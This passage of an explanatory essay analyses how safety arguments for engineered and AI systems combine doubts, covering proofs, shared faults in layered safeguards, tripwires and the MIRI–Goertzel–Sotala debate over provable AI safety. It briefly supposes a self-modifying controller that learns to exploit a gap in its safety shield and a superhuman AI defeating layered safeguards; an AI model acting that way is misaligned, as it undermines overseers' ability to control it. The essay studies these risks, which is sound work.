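| The network exceeds its error bound | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Risk that the specification permits | 0% | 0% | 0% |
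| Chance of harm, at most | 7.11% | 7.10% | 37.10% |

Perfecting the proof lowers the total by a hundredth of a percentage point. If the engineers talked to people downstream and cut the doubt about the specification from 5% to 4%, the total would fall by a hundred times as much. But they still need the proof. Without it, they would have to rely on tests of the code, and if those left a 30% chance of a serious mistake, the total would rise to about 37%.

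A proof is more valuable the more doubt it removes about the design. Proving the reservoir's original one-line rule removes very little, because anyone can see that the rule does what it should. A proof helps much more with a compiler, since random testing found mistranslations in every unproved compiler that Yang and colleagues tried.

The five chances don't have to be independent. If they were, the chance that at least one thing goes wrong would be 7.00%, and if the smaller problems arose only together with the largest, it would be 5%. Patrick Suppes established a general version of this rule in 1966. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013), the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion can't exceed the sum of the uncertainties of its premises. A refined version gives less weight to premises that can replace each other. Suppose the engineers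 have two reasons to believe that the river never rises by more than 4 metres, each with a 2% chance of being wrong, and either would be enough. The refined rule counts half of each 2% chance, for a total of 2%. If the two reasons are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 0.04%.

The 0.01% figure for a flawed proof may look optimistic, given how often mathematicians make mistakes. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* quotes an editor of *Mathematical Reviews* who thought that most new results were true but that perhaps half the proofs were wrong. When a German publisher prepared David Hilbert's collected papers, Olga Taussky-Todd spent three years correcting them, and she could repair all but one without major changes to the theorems. So a flawed proof often has a true conclusion, and a shield with a flawed proof may still work. This reassurance applies mainly to proofs by people,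 who tend to try to prove things that are true, unlike a learner that searches for anything a proof checker will accept.

An argument with more components needs more confidence in each one to reach the same overall confidence. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined part of a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. This part claimed that a developer could detect a new kind of AI-enabled cyberattack and take its AI offline within seven days. The claim rested on seven components, and 95% confidence in the whole required about 99.3% confidence in each, which they thought would be extremely hard to achieve. They also wrote, incorrectly, that adding up the doubts assumes the components are independent. Multiplying the confidences does assume this.

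They also noticed that every extra claim lowers the calculated confidence, so a more thorough safety case can look worse than a careless one. An engineer can raise the calculated confidence by leaving a doubt off the list. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), which sets out the method they used, calls confidence a "weakest link" phenomenon and recommends about the same high confidence in every claim. In the reservoir example, the specification is the weakest link.

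Self-modification affects the five chances differently. If the engineers retrain the camera's network every year and test each version at 99.9% confidence, the chance of a testing error grows from 0.1% for one version to 2% for twenty, unless they spread a fixed error budget over all the tests. The doubt about the proof stays at 0.01% because the same theorem covers every version. The doubt about the specification may grow if the system becomes more capable, because it may then find more ways to cause harm that nobody thought to exclude.

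### The floor under a very small risk

The sum treats every flaw as if it led to harm, which makes it pessimistic. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, separated the chance of a flaw from the chance of disaster if there is one. Let *X* be a catastrophe and *A* the event that the argument in a risk report is sound. Then

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) · P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) · P(not *A*).

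A report gives only P(*X* | *A*), the chance of catastrophe if its own argument is sound. Suppose that figure is one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the possibility of a flaw adds a risk of one in a million. The true risk is then about a thousand times the calculated one, and lowering the calculated figure further can't bring it below one in a million. Even a report that concludes a catastrophe is impossible shows only that P(*X* | *A*) is zero. The dam's one-in-a-million certificate has the same kind of limit, because its world model may contain errors.

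Flawed arguments are common enough for this to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every paper were scrutinized as closely as those in the top journals. They also describe fears that a particle collider in the United States might create "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth. Physicists argued that the chance was below two in a billion per year. If each of the roughly 30 steps in their argument had only a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the risk they calculated.

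The argument was in fact flawed, because it relied partly on the Earth's having survived natural collisions of the same kind, and nobody would be here to notice if it hadn't. Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed this out after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate was even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year, so here too the conclusion survived. But a flaw can also make the conclusion wrong. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but their model neglected the contribution of one form of lithium. The yield was 15 megatons, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

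Ord and colleagues argue that when the calculated risk is close to zero, a flaw in the argument can't mean that the real risk is much lower, though they accept that in general a flawed calculation could be too high as easily as too low. A harder problem, which they admit, is that nobody has a good way to estimate P(*X* | not *A*), so their formula shows that a tiny figure is too low without showing what the right figure is.

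One recommendation is to back up a safety argument with others that don't share its weaknesses. A later safety study of the Large Hadron Collider, for example, argued that any black holes would quickly decay, and that they would be harmless even if they didn't, so a disaster would require several arguments to fail together.

### Software that is possibly perfect

Engineers can build the same kind of backup into a machine. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, studied systems in which either of two components can put the system in a safe state. Their example is the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain. Its main protection system has about 100,000 lines of code, and regulators required it to fail on no more than one demand in a thousand. A second, much simpler system can also shut down the reactor.

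Experiments have shown that complicated systems don't fail independently, even if separate teams built them. Some demands are harder than others, so if one system fails on a demand, the other is more likely to fail on it too. If each of two systems fails on one demand in a thousand, both will therefore fail together on more than one in a million.

Littlewood and Rushby avoid this problem by asking a different question about the simple system. They call it perfect if it will never suffer a critical failure, however long it runs. Its designers can't be certain of that, so the system is only "possibly perfect". Let *p*ₐ be the chance that the complicated system fails on a random demand, and *p*ᵦ the chance that the simple one is imperfect. Then

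P(both fail on a random demand) ≤ *p*ₐ · *p*ᵦ.

The two systems can both fail on a demand only if the complicated one fails and the simple one is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby cautiously assume that an imperfect simple system fails whenever the complicated one does. They can still multiply the probability that the complicated system fails by the probability that the simple one is imperfect, because whether the simple system is perfect doesn't change from one demand to the next. Once both probabilities are known, a failure of the complicated system on one demand gives no further information about whether the simple one is perfect.

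Suppose the reservoir's forecaster and controller miss one dangerous flood in a thousand, and there is a 1% chance that the shield is imperfect. The chance that both they and the shield fail in a given flood is at most one in 100,000. This bound is calculated as if an imperfect shield fails whenever the forecaster does, so it holds even if both are weak in the same conditions, such as heavy rain on melting snow.

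Because nobody knows *p*ₐ and *p*ᵦ exactly, the formula also requires people's doubts about the two to be independent, and they often aren't. If the engineers have misunderstood what the dam needs, for example, both systems may be wrong. Littlewood and Rushby add a term *C* for shared faults, which makes the bound roughly *C* + *P*ₐ · *P*ᵦ, where *P*ₐ and *P*ᵦ are the assessors' own estimates. They suggest one in 100,000 for *C*, one in a thousand for *P*ₐ and one in a hundred for *P*ᵦ, which gives a total of two in 100,000. If the assessors could justify one in 10,000 for both *P*ₐ and *P*ᵦ, the product would fall to one in 100 million, but *C* would keep the total at about one in 100,000.

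Their example of a common fault is an Airbus A340 that lost two engines over Europe in 2005 with plenty of fuel in its other tanks. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the "healthier" one was in charge, but a fault stopped its commands from reaching the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored its alarms unless both pump computers had failed. The designers' mistaken idea of "healthy" therefore disabled both the pumps and the backup warning.

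A valid proof doesn't guarantee that software is perfect in this sense, because the specification may be wrong. But it is evidence that lowers *p*ᵦ, and Littlewood and Rushby think values between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 are credible for simple, thoroughly verified software.

Self-improvement can make the multiplication invalid. Suppose the system tests new versions of its controller with the shield in place and rewards them for storing more water. If the shield has a gap, a version that exploits it may get the best score, so the controller becomes more dangerous precisely when the shield is imperfect. If the controller then fails in half of all floods, the chance that both fail is 1% × 50%, or 0.5%, which is 500 times the result of multiplying the original figures.

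### Proof as a condition for building AI

This arithmetic doesn't settle whether developers should have to prove an advanced AI safe before they build it. In 2013 MIRI thought that proof was necessary but couldn't guarantee friendliness. It said "If we prove it correct, it might work", but that without a proof "it definitely won't work".

The second half of that message is a much stronger claim than the first. It means replacing the table's 30% for an unproved design with a figure close to 100%. The main support for such a figure is Yudkowsky's argument that risk accumulates, which assumes that the system modifies itself a great many times and that the risks of each modification are independent.

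Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher and former Director of Research at the Singularity Institute (later renamed MIRI), had already rejected this kind of requirement in an October 2010 post. He described what he called the institute's "Scary Idea", that anyone who builds advanced AI without something like a proof of safety will very probably end the human race. He couldn't find a clear argument for it, so he constructed one from four premises: most possible minds would not care about people, human values are fragile, an AI might improve itself too fast for anyone to stop it, and such an AI would probably turn out badly unless its design was provably friendly. Goertzel found the first premise plausible and doubted the others.

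He also doubted that provably safe AI was feasible, because physicists might revise the laws on which a proof relied and "friendliness" was too vague to state mathematically. He suspected that any highly intelligent system with realistic computing resources would be fundamentally unpredictable. This last objection is the weakest, because the shield's theorem holds for any forecast, predictable or not. The problem with physics is worse than he suggested, since rowhammer attacks broke an assumption about memory chips without any new physics. The vagueness of "friendliness" remains a serious obstacle.

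Goertzel wanted researchers to build early systems, such as artificial toddlers and robot maids, study their ethics as well as their intelligence, and then decide whether to go further. He also argued that more people would die if research were delayed, because advanced AI could help cure diseases. Yudkowsky objects to this kind of plan in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect disaster. He expects that many of a superintelligent system's problems won't appear in systems too weak to be dangerous, and says people won't get a second try once a dangerous system fails. Experiments with early systems can reveal some problems but can't rule out new ones later.

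### Several fallible safeguards

A developer might also combine safeguards that are individually unreliable. In *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan* (2013), Sotala and a co-author argued that a team insisting on proofs would probably lose the race to teams that didn't, and that the winners would need safety measures suited to messy, unproved systems. Even a provably friendly design would need such measures, they added, because engineers would have to make compromises when building it.

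The post compares two strategies. One has a 10% chance of achieving complete safety. The other has a 40% chance of success, but success would give only a 40% chance of safety. The second looks better because its overall chance of safety is 16%, against 10% for the first. These figures were only illustrative, though, and different ones could reverse the result. If success with the second strategy gave a 20% chance of safety, its overall chance would be 8%. Sotala and a co-author proposed pursuing both strategies, and accepted that proof might be the only hope if the first general AI were certain to improve itself explosively soon after its creation.

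Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he had seen many ideas whose inventors thought they had a 40% chance of working, when he knew they had none. In his view, people who settle for 40% never examine a problem closely enough to discover that their design will fail. He wanted proofs for self-modifications because he knew of no other way to keep the total risk below 100%, and he denied that he was seeking perfect safety.

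Another commenter asked what would happen if the proofs were wrong, and received the usual answer from computer security, which is to use several layers of protection so that no single error is fatal. Yudkowsky accepted that developers could install tripwires, which would halt the AI if it did something a correctly designed system would never do, but he called such measures "fallback strategies rather than core strategies". They are useful because they show early that the whole approach is failing, so that people can abandon it. He thought it suicidal to fix the problem that had triggered the tripwire and carry on. He added that a tripwire would survive self-modification only if the AI's own goals favoured being suspended and examined in such cases, and that nobody knew how to arrange this.

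The commenter who favoured layers pointed out that two safeguards are harder to beat than one unless they always fail together. An opponent answered that a superhuman AI would almost certainly find a single weakness that defeated them all. They disagreed about Littlewood and Rushby's *C*. Three independent safeguards that each fail 10% of the time all fail together 0.1% of the time. If there is also a 5% chance of a weakness common to all three, the figure rises to about 5.1%, and a fourth safeguard with the same weakness would hardly help. Yudkowsky's opponents were right that layers reduce the risk, but the size of the reduction depends on the chance of a shared weakness, which nobody in the discussion could estimate. A proof can be one of the layers, but it can share the others' weaknesses if they all rely on the same mistaken idea of safety.

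### What Yudkowsky and Soares ask for now

By 2022 Yudkowsky had stopped presenting proof as a requirement. In *AGI Ruin* he wrote that by "alignment" he did not mean anything provable. He would accept a powerful AI that did some crucial piece of engineering with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, and he no longer cared what method its builders used. He also said that people could in principle overcome all the difficulties if they had a hundred years and unlimited attempts.

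On the website of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares say they are not calling for provably safe AI. They think a proof that a superintelligence will be good is probably impossible even in principle, since people may be wrong about how the world works. Even if such a proof were possible, they doubt it would be worthwhile, and they approve of society taking justified risks. They object to building superintelligence now because they think it would predictably kill everyone. They compare the situation to a car heading for a cliff, where the cliff is a more urgent problem than faulty seatbelts.

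This differs little from MIRI's 2013 position on guarantees. MIRI already denied then that a proof could ensure a good outcome, and it never asked for the proof that Yudkowsky and Soares decline to demand. The view of whether a proof is necessary has changed more. The 2013 view was that an AI nobody had proved correct "definitely" wouldn't work, but by 2022 any method was acceptable if it gave people good reason to expect survivors. Yudkowsky has not become more optimistic. He puts the risk near 100% and wants developers to stop, so it matters little to him whether a proof would lower the chance of disaster from 37% to 7%.
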